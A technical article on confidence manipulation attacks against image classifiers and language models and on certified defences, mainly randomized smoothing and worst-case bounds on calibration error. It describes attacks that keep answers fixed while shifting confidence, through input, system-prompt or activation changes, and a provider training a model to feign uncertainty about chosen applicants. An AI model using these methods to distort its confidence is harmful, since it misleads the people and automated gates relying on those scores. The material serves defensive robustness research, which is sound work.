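# Detecting and Certifying Against Confidence Manipulation in Language Models

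## What confidence manipulation is and what a defence must do

Confidence manipulation means changing how certain a machine-learning model appears without changing its answer. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how likely the answer is to be right, and people and programs use the score to make decisions. For example, a clinic might accept a model's reading of a scan above some score and send the rest to a doctor. Anyone who can change the scores can change which scans a doctor sees, and checking only whether the answers are still right would not reveal the manipulation.

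Researchers first studied the problem on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories and output a probability for each. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and has no single built-in confidence score. Its confidence can be measured in at least three ways, and an attacker may be able to change one measurement without changing the others.

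### One question, three scores

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model asked for the drug's target sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutant, under identical instructions. Suppose that this time it answers G12C. The numbers that follow are made up, but the arithmetic is standard.

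Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.432. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the product, about 0.76.

Verbalised confidence is a number that the model writes in its output when the prompt asks for one, such as the 90% in "KRAS G12C, 90%". The score is 0.90, and no formula relates it to the 0.76.

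Sampling-based uncertainty means asking again and seeing how much the answers disagree. Suppose ten attempts produce G12C seven times and G12D three times. The share that agree, 0.7, can serve as a confidence score directly. Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy instead. They group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. With $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

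$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which here comes to $-(0.7 \log 0.7 + 0.3 \log 0.3) = 0.61$ in natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree would give 0, and ten that all differ would give 2.30. Entropy measures doubt, so a high value means low confidence.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have reliable token probabilities but unreliable verbalised confidence, or the reverse. Users see the text, so they rely on the verbalised figure, while token probabilities matter more to programs that decide automatically when to withhold an answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-14B rose with its token probabilities in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. The stated confidence was less closely related to an entropy computed over the answer options, and that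 relationship often had the wrong sign.

Each score also has its own weakness. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that its token probabilities might, in principle, still be low. Token probabilities are easy to read where the provider exposes them, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) raises the possibility that they are less reliable for recent reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Stated confidence is noisy. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), averaging several stated figures usually beat asking once, with exceptions on a dataset where the models were already accurate and a few stray samples lowered the average.

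Confidence scores can change a lot with no attacker present. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open language models on four question-answering datasets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it when measuring its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for a guess and a probability. A defender who wants to show that a score is stable therefore has to fix the surrounding wording first. Someone who can edit that wording can change the score substantially without a more sophisticated attack, although in live use a new prompt may change the answer too.

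### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers with that score that are correct, so four in five answers scored 0.8 should be right. Almost all work on defences uses the same two measures of the mismatch. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) gives both in the form below.

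Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.9, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five with confidence 0.6, and three of those are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

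The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correctness counted as 1 or 0. For the same ten answers it is

$$\frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 3(0.4)^2 + 2(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.205.$$

Lower values are better for both. Some papers use a Brier score that sums the squared error over every possible label, which gives larger numbers, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

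ECE and the Brier score can both fail to show that confidence scores have stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If all ten scores are replaced with 0.7, the overall accuracy, they carry no information about which answers are right, yet the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score barely moves, to 0.21. A third measure, AUROC, does show the loss. It is the probability that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the example, it drops from 0.62 to 0.5.

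### The confidence attack

Write $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}(x)$ for the model's answer and $z(x)$ for the confidence in that answer. A confidence attack looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; |z(x') - z(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x).$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the inputs, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ is the largest distance that the threat model (the description of what the attacker can do) allows. For images, $d$ is often the largest change to any one pixel, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each pixel by about 3% of its range. For text, $d$ could be the number of replaced words. Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, which tries to make the answer wrong, confidence manipulation must keep the answer the same.

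Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, searched within a radius for inputs that make familiar data look unfamiliar to a classifier, or unfamiliar data look familiar. They did not require the predicted label to stay the same. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced the attack that leaves every prediction unchanged. It adjusts each pixel to lower the model's confidence when its label is right and raise it when the label is wrong. If an adjustment changes the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to fifteen times, and otherwise leaves the image alone.

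Very small changes to an image are enough to manipulate confidence. An ordinary attack fails unless it pushes the image across the boundary between two categories. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack only needs to reorder images on their own side of the boundary, so any movement helps. They attacked ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They saw only its labels and computed the pixel changes using ten other networks of the same design. With no pixel moving by more than 0.005 of its range, the Brier score (the version summed over labels) rose from 0.336 to 0.652, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The attack had less effect on EfficientNetB0, a network of a different design from the ten stand-ins, whose score rose from 0.322 to 0.470.

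The attacker usually needs to know which answers are right, or have a decent guess. But someone who wants to bankrupt the lender can raise confidence in "approve" and lower it in "reject" for every applicant, without knowing who would repay.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four forms of attack on a model's confidence. An underconfidence attack narrows the gap in probability between the chosen label and the runner-up without changing which label is chosen. An overconfidence attack pushes the chosen label's probability towards 1. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. A random confidence attack picks a random target score for each input and moves the confidence towards it, so the scores look plausible but mean very little. The table gives the paper's results for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures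 in 100 categories. The network's accuracy was 0.881 throughout.

| Attack | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 |

The rise from 0.052 to 0.606 is the main result, but it comes from earlier work on image models and is not an estimate for language models.

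Obadinma and colleagues also prove that the maximum miscalibration attack can raise the ECE to at most $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of possible labels. In the example of ten yes-or-no answers, seven are correct, and the attacker can lower their confidence to just above 0.5 before the answer flips, which contributes $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ to the ECE. The attacker can raise the confidence of the three wrong answers to 1, which contributes 0.3. The total is 0.65, which equals the bound of $1 - 0.7/2$, and the Brier score rises from 0.205 to 0.475. For the ResNet, the bound is about 0.99, but the measured attack stopped well below it because the researchers capped the number of steps.

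Overconfidence did little damage in the table because the network was nearly always right, so high confidence was mostly deserved. It would do more damage in a less accurate model, and language models can be less accurate. In about half of Kim and Kang's 20 pairings of model and dataset, fewer than half the answers were correct. Raising confidence also takes more queries than lowering it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower the ResNet's score by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For a Vision Transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, the averages were 20 and 884.

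With free text, "the same answer" needs a definition. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, used the strictest one, requiring the full written answer to stay identical to the last byte. They attacked four models that answer questions about pictures, altering only the picture, within 8/255. They measured confidence in seven ways, including token probabilities and small classifiers that use the model's internal activations. Before the attack, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on model and dataset. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower everywhere, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. An attacker who did not know which answers were right, and used the model's initial confidence as a guide, still reduced AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 on the two scores where the researchers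 could test this fairly. However, the attacker had full access to the models' internals and could make tiny, easily hidden changes to an image, whereas replacing a word in a question is a coarser change.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker with the least access controls only the question, through its wording or an attached image. An attacker with more access controls the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that an operator places before every user's question, along with any worked examples. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) lowered verbalised confidence by changing the question's wording, the system prompt and the worked examples. The system prompt matters more than any one question because a single change to it affects every later user.

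An attacker who has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can manipulate its confidence without changing the input. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations raised or lowered its stated confidence roughly in proportion to the strength of the addition. The attacker can also be the model's provider. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that trains its own model to look unsure about chosen groups of applicants while still labelling them correctly, then uses the low scores as an excuse to stall them. Limiting changes to the input doesn't prevent either attack, because the input never changes.

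An attacker's knowledge matters separately from their access. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals and compute which small change moves the confidence score most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

### Certificates, empirical defences and four tests

A defence can offer a proof or a track record. A certificate is a proof. For a given input it supplies a radius $R$ and two numbers $l$ and $u$ such that

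$$l \le z(x') \le u \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le R,$$

whatever method the attacker uses to find $x'$. Emde and colleagues pair it with a guarantee that the answer stays the same over the same radius. If an answer has confidence 0.8 and a certified range from 0.7 to 0.87, no change inside the radius can push it below a threshold of 0.6. Outside the radius the certificate promises nothing, and a range from 0.1 to 0.95 would be true and nearly useless. Nor does it show that 0.8 was the right score to begin with.

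An empirical defence has been tested against particular attacks but has no proof of robustness. It may work on large models where no useful certificate exists, but someone can always come up with a better attack. Four tests apply to both kinds of defence.

**Confidence under attack.** The defender reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC before and after the attack, at a stated radius, and ideally the effect on any decision that uses the score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured that effect for a gate that accepts confident answers and rejects the rest. They set its threshold to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean inputs. Under attack, the gate accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one case, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 0.744 to 0.182, below the 0.5 expected from accepting answers at random.

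A defence must keep confidence well calibrated on inputs that nobody has attacked. A model that always reports 0.7 is immune to every confidence attack but useless, and less extreme versions of this problem are common. Emde and colleagues attacked ordinary image classifiers and others trained on adversarially altered images, and measured expected calibration error (ECE) using equal-sized groups. On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, their worst attack raised the ordinary network's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2%, but the adversarially trained network's only from 9.0% to 13.5%, so the defence looks worthwhile for anyone who expects attacks. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of pictures, the adversarially trained network had an ECE of 20.7% with no attack at all, which was higher than the ordinary network's 18.8% under the worst attack they tried.

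A defence must work against attacks that raise confidence as well as attacks that lower it. Raising every low score would repair much of the damage from an underconfidence attack, but it would also give wrong answers the high scores that an overconfidence attacker wants. When a defence has results for only one direction, the missing results are often for overconfidence attacks, which get wrong answers past a confidence gate.

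*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then patches the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though most of their inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen.

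Attacking a different score can do more damage than attacking the defended one. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a classifier with a separate component that decides which predictions to reject. Its error rate on accepted predictions rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked the rejecting component, and to 8.29% when they attacked the classifier's ordinary probabilities instead. A careful evaluation therefore runs several attacks on each input and counts the worst result.

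## Certified bounds on a single confidence score

A certificate must hold for every small change to an input, and there are too many changes to test them all. Some methods instead track the range of possible values through a network layer by layer, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that nobody had made these work on networks large enough for ImageNet. Their alternative, randomised smoothing, builds on earlier work and replaces the network with an average of its outputs over many noisy copies of the input. However erratic the network is, a small change to the input can change this average only by a limited amount. The method needs numerical input, so researchers developed it on images, and smoothing text requires a different kind of noise.

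### Averaging over noisy copies

A colour image is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1. Take the category that the model picks for an image $x$, and write $z(x)$ for the score it gives that category. To smooth the score, the defender adds Gaussian noise, which means shifting every number in the list by its own random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The defender runs the model on the noisy copy, records the score for the category, and repeats this $m$ times with fresh noise. The average of the $m$ scores estimates

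$$\bar z(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[z(x+\delta)], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

the smoothed score that an infinite number of copies would give.

The defender also has to bound the estimate's sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, puts the true average within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/2m}$ of the measured one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the margin is about 0.06 for $m = 1{,}000$ copies and 0.006 for $m = 100{,}000$.

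In the original method of Cohen and colleagues, the model classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the share of copies assigned to the winning category determines a radius within which that category cannot change. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that this discards the model's confidence, because a copy scored at 51% for a category counts the same as one scored at 99%. If 95% of copies are assigned to the same category, each with a score barely above one half, the certified radius is large even though the model is close to guessing. They instead average the scores and certify that average.

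### Why the average cannot move fast

Suppose an attacker moves the image from $x$ to $x'$, a Euclidean distance of $R$. The noisy copies of $x'$ have the same distribution as the noisy copies of $x$, shifted by $R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, the two distributions overlap by about 80%, however many pixels the image has. The defender's average confidence score over the noisy copies can therefore change by at most 0.20.

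Knowing the average score $p$ around $x$ gives a sharper limit. Of all networks with this average, the worst is the one with the lowest average around $x'$. It gives high scores to points that are common around $x$ and rare around $x'$, which are the points on the side facing away from $x'$. It therefore scores 1 on that side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, and 0 on the other. A version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, proves that no other network with average $p$ around $x$ has a lower average around $x'$.

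Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. For a share $p$ of the cloud around $x$ to land on the high-scoring side, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ in the direction of the attack. Moving the cloud by $R$ shortens that distance to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) - R$. The same argument with the directions reversed gives an upper limit, and together they make the standard bound:

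$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \bar z(x') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

When $p = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 1.28$. A radius of $R = 0.25$ gives $R/\sigma = 0.5$, so the smoothed score stays between $\Phi(0.78) = 0.78$ and $\Phi(1.78) = 0.96$. At $R = 0.5$ the lower limit drops to $\Phi(0.28) = 0.61$. The answer still cannot change, because the scores of all categories add up to 1 and no other category can score above one half. If an operator accepts answers that score at least 0.8, this one stays accepted up to a radius of $0.5 \times (1.28 - 0.84) = 0.22$.

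Those figures hold only if $p$ is known exactly. In practice, the defender calculates the lower limit from the lowest plausible value of $p$ and the upper limit from the highest. With a measured average of 0.90 from 100,000 copies, the interval at $R = 0.25$ widens only slightly, to 0.77–0.97. With 1,000 copies, it widens to 0.69–0.99.

A deployed system receives an image that an attacker may already have altered, and it has no access to the clean original. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the symmetry of distance to bound the clean image's smoothed score anyway. If the clean image lies within $R$ of the received one, an interval computed from the received image contains that score.

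### Using the whole distribution of scores

The standard bound is the best possible if the defender knows only the average score. Kumar and colleagues instead use all 100,000 scores the defender has recorded.

Their starting point is that an average score can be split into levels. For each level $s$ between 0 and 1, let $p_s(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ scores at least $s$. The average score is the area under the curve of these probabilities:

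$$\bar z(x) = \int_0^1 p_s(x)\, ds.$$

Whether a copy reaches level $s$ is a yes-or-no matter, so $p_s$ is itself the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1, and the standard bound applies to it. After a move of length $R$, the probability of reaching level $s$ is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_s(x)) - R/\sigma)$. Choosing levels $s_1 < \dots < s_n$, with $s_0 = 0$, and adding up the strips between them gives the distribution-based bound:

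$$\bar z(x') \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}_{s_j}) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\underline{p}_{s_j}$ is the lowest value of $p_{s_j}(x)$ that fits the sample. The upper limit works the same way, with $s_{n+1} = 1$ and $\overline{p}_{s_j}$ for the highest value that fits:

$$\bar z(x') \;\le\; s_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_{j+1} - s_j)\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p}_{s_j}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

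Estimating a whole curve takes no more runs of the model than estimating one average. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error at every level at once, with the same margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/2m}$.

The table gives both bounds for three made-up models, each with an average score of 0.90, again using $\sigma = 0.5$, $R = 0.25$, 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Scores on the noisy copies | Standard bound | Distribution-based bound |
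|---|---|---|
| 1 on 90% of copies, 0 on the rest | 0.77–0.97 | 0.77–0.97 |
| 0.95 on half, 0.85 on half | 0.77–0.97 | 0.86–0.92 |
| 0.90 on every copy | 0.77–0.97 | 0.88–0.90 |

The standard bound uses only the average score, so when the average is 0.90 it has to allow for the model in the top row, whose scores jump between 0 and 1. A defender who has seen 100,000 scores between 0.85 and 0.95 can rule that model out. An attacker who moves the image can make the lower scores more common, but if almost no copies score below 0.85, the average has little room to fall. When the scores do jump between 0 and 1, the bound that uses the individual scores is the same as the standard one.

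Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that scores 0.55 on every noisy copy. A defender who knew this for certain could guarantee that no change to the input would move the average. The standard bound is the same for this model as for one that scores 1 on 55% of copies and 0 on the others. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 copies, it guarantees that the average score stays above one half only up to a radius of about 0.055, while the distribution-based bound guarantees this up to about 0.58. The second radius is still finite because, even after 100,000 identical scores, a few copies in a thousand could score differently.

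### Measurements on images

Kumar and colleagues first checked whether the older certificates, which cover only the answer, also indicated confidence. They took networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and compared each image's certified radius with its confidence score. The two were only weakly related, so a certificate that the answer will not change cannot replace a certificate on the score. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii.

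They then computed both confidence bounds on the same networks, with 100,000 copies per image, $\alpha = 0.001$, and noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50. They measured certified accuracy at a threshold, which is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly while its score provably stays above the threshold throughout the radius. The distribution-based bound gave clearly higher certified accuracy, for example at a radius of 0.25 with $\sigma = 0.25$. On CIFAR-10, they also computed the standard bound from the measured average with no deduction for sampling error, which unfairly favored it, but it still gave lower certified accuracy in most cases.

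These experiments cover only the lower limit, although the theorem also supplies the upper limit, which is the one that matters against overconfidence attacks. Emde and colleagues filled part of the gap by computing the full interval for 500 CIFAR-10 images at several noise levels and radii. The distribution-based interval was narrower throughout. More noise also gave narrower intervals, as the ratio $R/\sigma$ in the formulas suggests.

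Obadinma and colleagues tested the method on 100 random CIFAR-100 images and on two attacked versions of each, one from an underconfidence attack and one from an overconfidence attack. They computed the distribution-based lower limit for all three sets, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies. The average limit was somewhat lower for the underconfidence images than for the other two sets, but the differences were small compared with what they call "huge error bounds". Certified accuracy was 74% on the originals, 59% on the underconfidence images and 76% on the overconfidence images.

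This result supports the method less than it first appears to. The error bounds are so wide that the test could have missed a sizeable effect, and the 15-point drop in certified accuracy suggests that the underconfidence attack partly succeeded. Obadinma and colleagues built the attacks against the ordinary network, not its smoothed version, so the attacks were not adaptive. Their description of the training also mentions cropping and flipping the images but not adding noise, and a network that has never seen noisy images tends to do badly on them.

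The certificate also gave no reason to expect similar limits. The attack could shift every colour value by 0.05, which on an image of 224 by 224 pixels can add up to a distance of about 19, while certified radii at this noise level stay below 1. If the limits barely moved, it is because the random noise happened to drown out the attack's pattern, and a different attack might still work despite the noise.

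### Later tightening

Researchers have since developed several other methods that narrow the gap between what a smoothed model does and what the defender can prove about it. Most of these methods were designed to certify answers, so it is less certain how much they help with confidence scores.

One way to tighten the bound is to rule out more of the worst-case networks. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the gradient of the smoothed score, which is how steeply the score changes around $x$. The worst-case network behind the standard bound has the steepest gradient possible, so measuring a gentler slope rules it out. However, the paper's method for estimating the gradient from samples assumes a model that outputs only 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover graded confidence scores. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022)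 bounds smoothed scores using their mean and variance, which it estimates with the same inequality that Kumar and colleagues used for the whole curve. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* notes that constraining the average and the whole distribution together gives a provably tighter bound than constraining either alone. It uses only the distribution, which already gave a tighter bound than the average in practice.

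Another approach is to shrink the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that swing as widely as possible. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, replace it with the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin depends on the variance $S$ actually observed:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\alpha)}{m}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(m-1)}.$$

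For the model in the middle row of the table, whose scores are 0.85 or 0.95, the variance is 0.0025, and the margin at 100,000 copies falls from 0.006 with Hoeffding's bound to 0.0008 with Bernstein's. If the scores were 0 or 1 with equal chance, the Bernstein margin would be slightly wider than Hoeffding's.

Delattre and colleagues also show why smoother networks need fewer noisy copies to certify. The variance of the noisy scores is at most $\sigma^2 L^2$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its score can change per unit of distance. Computing $L$ exactly is intractable for ordinary networks, so they measure the variance directly. They report better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including for networks they did not retrain, but this is again the accuracy of answers.

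Voráček (2024) shows in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that most inputs do not need the full 100,000 copies if the only question is whether an answer is stable at one particular radius. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are error margins that stay valid as the sample grows, so the defender can stop sampling as soon as the evidence is good enough and keep the same guarantee. Checking whether a score can fall below 0.8, as a confidence gate does, is a similar yes-or-no question, so confidence sequences should help there too.

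### What the certificate does not cover

The bound applies only to the smoothed score. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes smoothing as turning the model into a new classifier and certifying that classifier. The original network remains as easy to attack as before, so the certificate gives users no protection if the operator shows them the original network's score.

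Smoothing makes the model less accurate because it has to recognise images through the noise. More noise narrows the interval but lowers accuracy further. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at 0.50 and 44% at 1.00, while the ordinary ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked was right on 76%.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. With 100,000 copies, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a single graphics card. A language model that took one second per answer, running one copy at a time, would need more than a day for each question. Answering without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies, but a confidence score averaged over so few copies is imprecise. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can be off by nearly 0.2 at the same $\alpha$,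 so the score the user sees could fall outside the interval the operator has certified, even without an attack.

The voting version is also vulnerable when it uses too few copies. Cohen and colleagues' procedure declines to answer when the vote is too close, and they note that an attacker can cause close votes deliberately. If a system sends undecided cases to a human reviewer, this could create a very long queue.

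Smoothing at these noise levels certifies only changes much smaller than those in published attacks, if the attacker can change every pixel. Within a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value completely or 1,000 of them by 8 steps out of 255. Most confidence attacks on images change every pixel slightly, and those changes add up. Even Galil and El-Yaniv's shifts of at most 0.005 per pixel can come to a distance of about 1.9 over a 224-by-224 colour image. At that distance, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the standard interval for a score of 0.90 would run from below 0.01 to almost 1.

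The guarantee is also statistical. With $\alpha = 0.001$, each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, so an operator who certifies a million scores should allow for up to a thousand false certificates.

Finally, a stable score may still be wrong. Kumar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee calibration. *SmoothMix* (2021) found that adversarially altered images usually received significantly higher smoothed confidence than the originals, and therefore larger certified radii. Calibration measures whether scores match the share of correct answers across many inputs, so assessing it under attack requires combining the intervals over a whole dataset.

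## Certified bounds on calibration error and on prediction sets

If an operator has a certified range for every score in a dataset, setting each score to the most damaging end of its range and computing the ECE can underestimate how badly calibrated the scores could become under attack. ECE compares averages over groups of answers, so a score that is too high can cancel one that is too low in the same group. An attacker can do more harm by moving all the scores in a group in the same direction, or by pushing a score across the border into another group.

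Operators need the dataset-wide figure because they monitor it. Emde and colleagues describe a lender that prices loans using a model's confidence and regularly checks its calibration. If an attacker makes the scores too high, the lender underestimates its risks and suffers unexpected defaults, and if the attacker makes them too low, its loans become uncompetitive. The attacker may also want the lender to notice the abnormal calibration, because the lender may then take the model offline to investigate. The attack can therefore shut down the service without changing any answers.

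### Four attacks that keep the answer

Emde and colleagues built a family of attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a chosen label. The attacker picks either the true label or the model's predicted label, then alters the image to raise or lower that label's probability. The attack checks before each step that the prediction has not changed, and stops if it has. The two versions that target the predicted label do not require the true labels.

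The table gives the ECE of two ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, one trained normally and one trained on adversarially altered images. The alterations change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the true label's probability | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the true label's probability | 1.06% | 7.36% |
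| Lower the predicted label's probability | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the predicted label's probability | 23.72% | 0.91% |

An attacker who knows the right answers does roughly twice as much damage to the ordinary network, but one who doesn't can still push its ECE to about 25%. An overconfidence attack made the adversarially trained network almost perfectly calibrated (bottom right), probably because the network was underconfident to begin with. Testing this defence only against overconfidence attacks would have made it look very effective and missed the rise to 13.54% in the row above.

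At a larger radius of 3/255, the strongest attack raised the ordinary network's ECE to 46.92%, slightly less than at 2/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 3/255, so the true worst case cannot have shrunk, and the attack must have missed it. Attacks give only a lower bound on the possible damage, so they cannot provide the upper bound a defender needs.

### The worst Brier score

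The Brier score is the easy case. For each answer $n$, smoothing guarantees that the answer stays fixed and that its score stays between $l_n$ and $u_n$. Emde and colleagues show that the worst Brier score within those ranges is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{n \text{ correct}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{n \text{ wrong}} u_n^2\right].$$

Each answer adds its own squared error and these errors can't cancel, so the attacker does the most damage by pushing the confidence in every correct answer down to its lower limit and in every wrong answer up to its upper limit. The formula depends on the guarantee that the answers don't change, because an attacker who could turn a correct answer into a wrong one could do more damage than the formula allows for.

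In a simple example, a model gives four answers. Three are correct, each with confidence 0.8 and a certified range of 0.6 to 0.9. One is wrong, with confidence 0.6 and a certified range of 0.4 to 0.8. The Brier score before any attack is $(3 \times 0.2^2 + 0.6^2)/4 = 0.12$. The worst possible score within these ranges is $(3 \times 0.4^2 + 0.8^2)/4 = 0.28$.

### The worst ECE

With the same four answers in a single group, accuracy and average confidence are both 0.75, so the ECE starts at zero.

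| Scores | Correct answers | Wrong answer | Brier score | ECE, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Worst for the Brier score | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Worst for ECE | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The scores that maximize the Brier score lower the average confidence only to 0.65, because the wrong answer's score rises while the others fall. Lowering all four scores brings the average to 0.55 and the ECE to 0.20. Raising all four gives an ECE of only 0.125.

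The worst-case ECE also depends on how the operator groups the scores. Suppose the operator uses two groups, one for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest. All four answers start in the upper group, so the ECE is still zero. But the attacker can now lower the wrong answer's score to just under 0.5, which moves it into the lower group, where no correct answer offsets it. With the correct answers at 0.6, the ECE is $(3 \times 0.4 + 0.5)/4$, or about 0.425. Splitting the scores into two groups more than doubles the worst-case ECE, even though the model and its certified ranges are the same.

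With thousands of answers and 15 groups, nobody can try every arrangement one by one. Emde and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Let $a_{nm}$ be 1 if the attacker puts answer $n$ in group $m$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g_{nm}$ be the answer's gap in that group, which is its correctness (1 or 0) minus the score it would have there. The net gap in group $m$ is then $G_m = \sum_n a_{nm}\,g_{nm}$, and the program is

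$$\text{maximise} \quad \frac{|G_1| + |G_2| + \dots + |G_M|}{N}.$$

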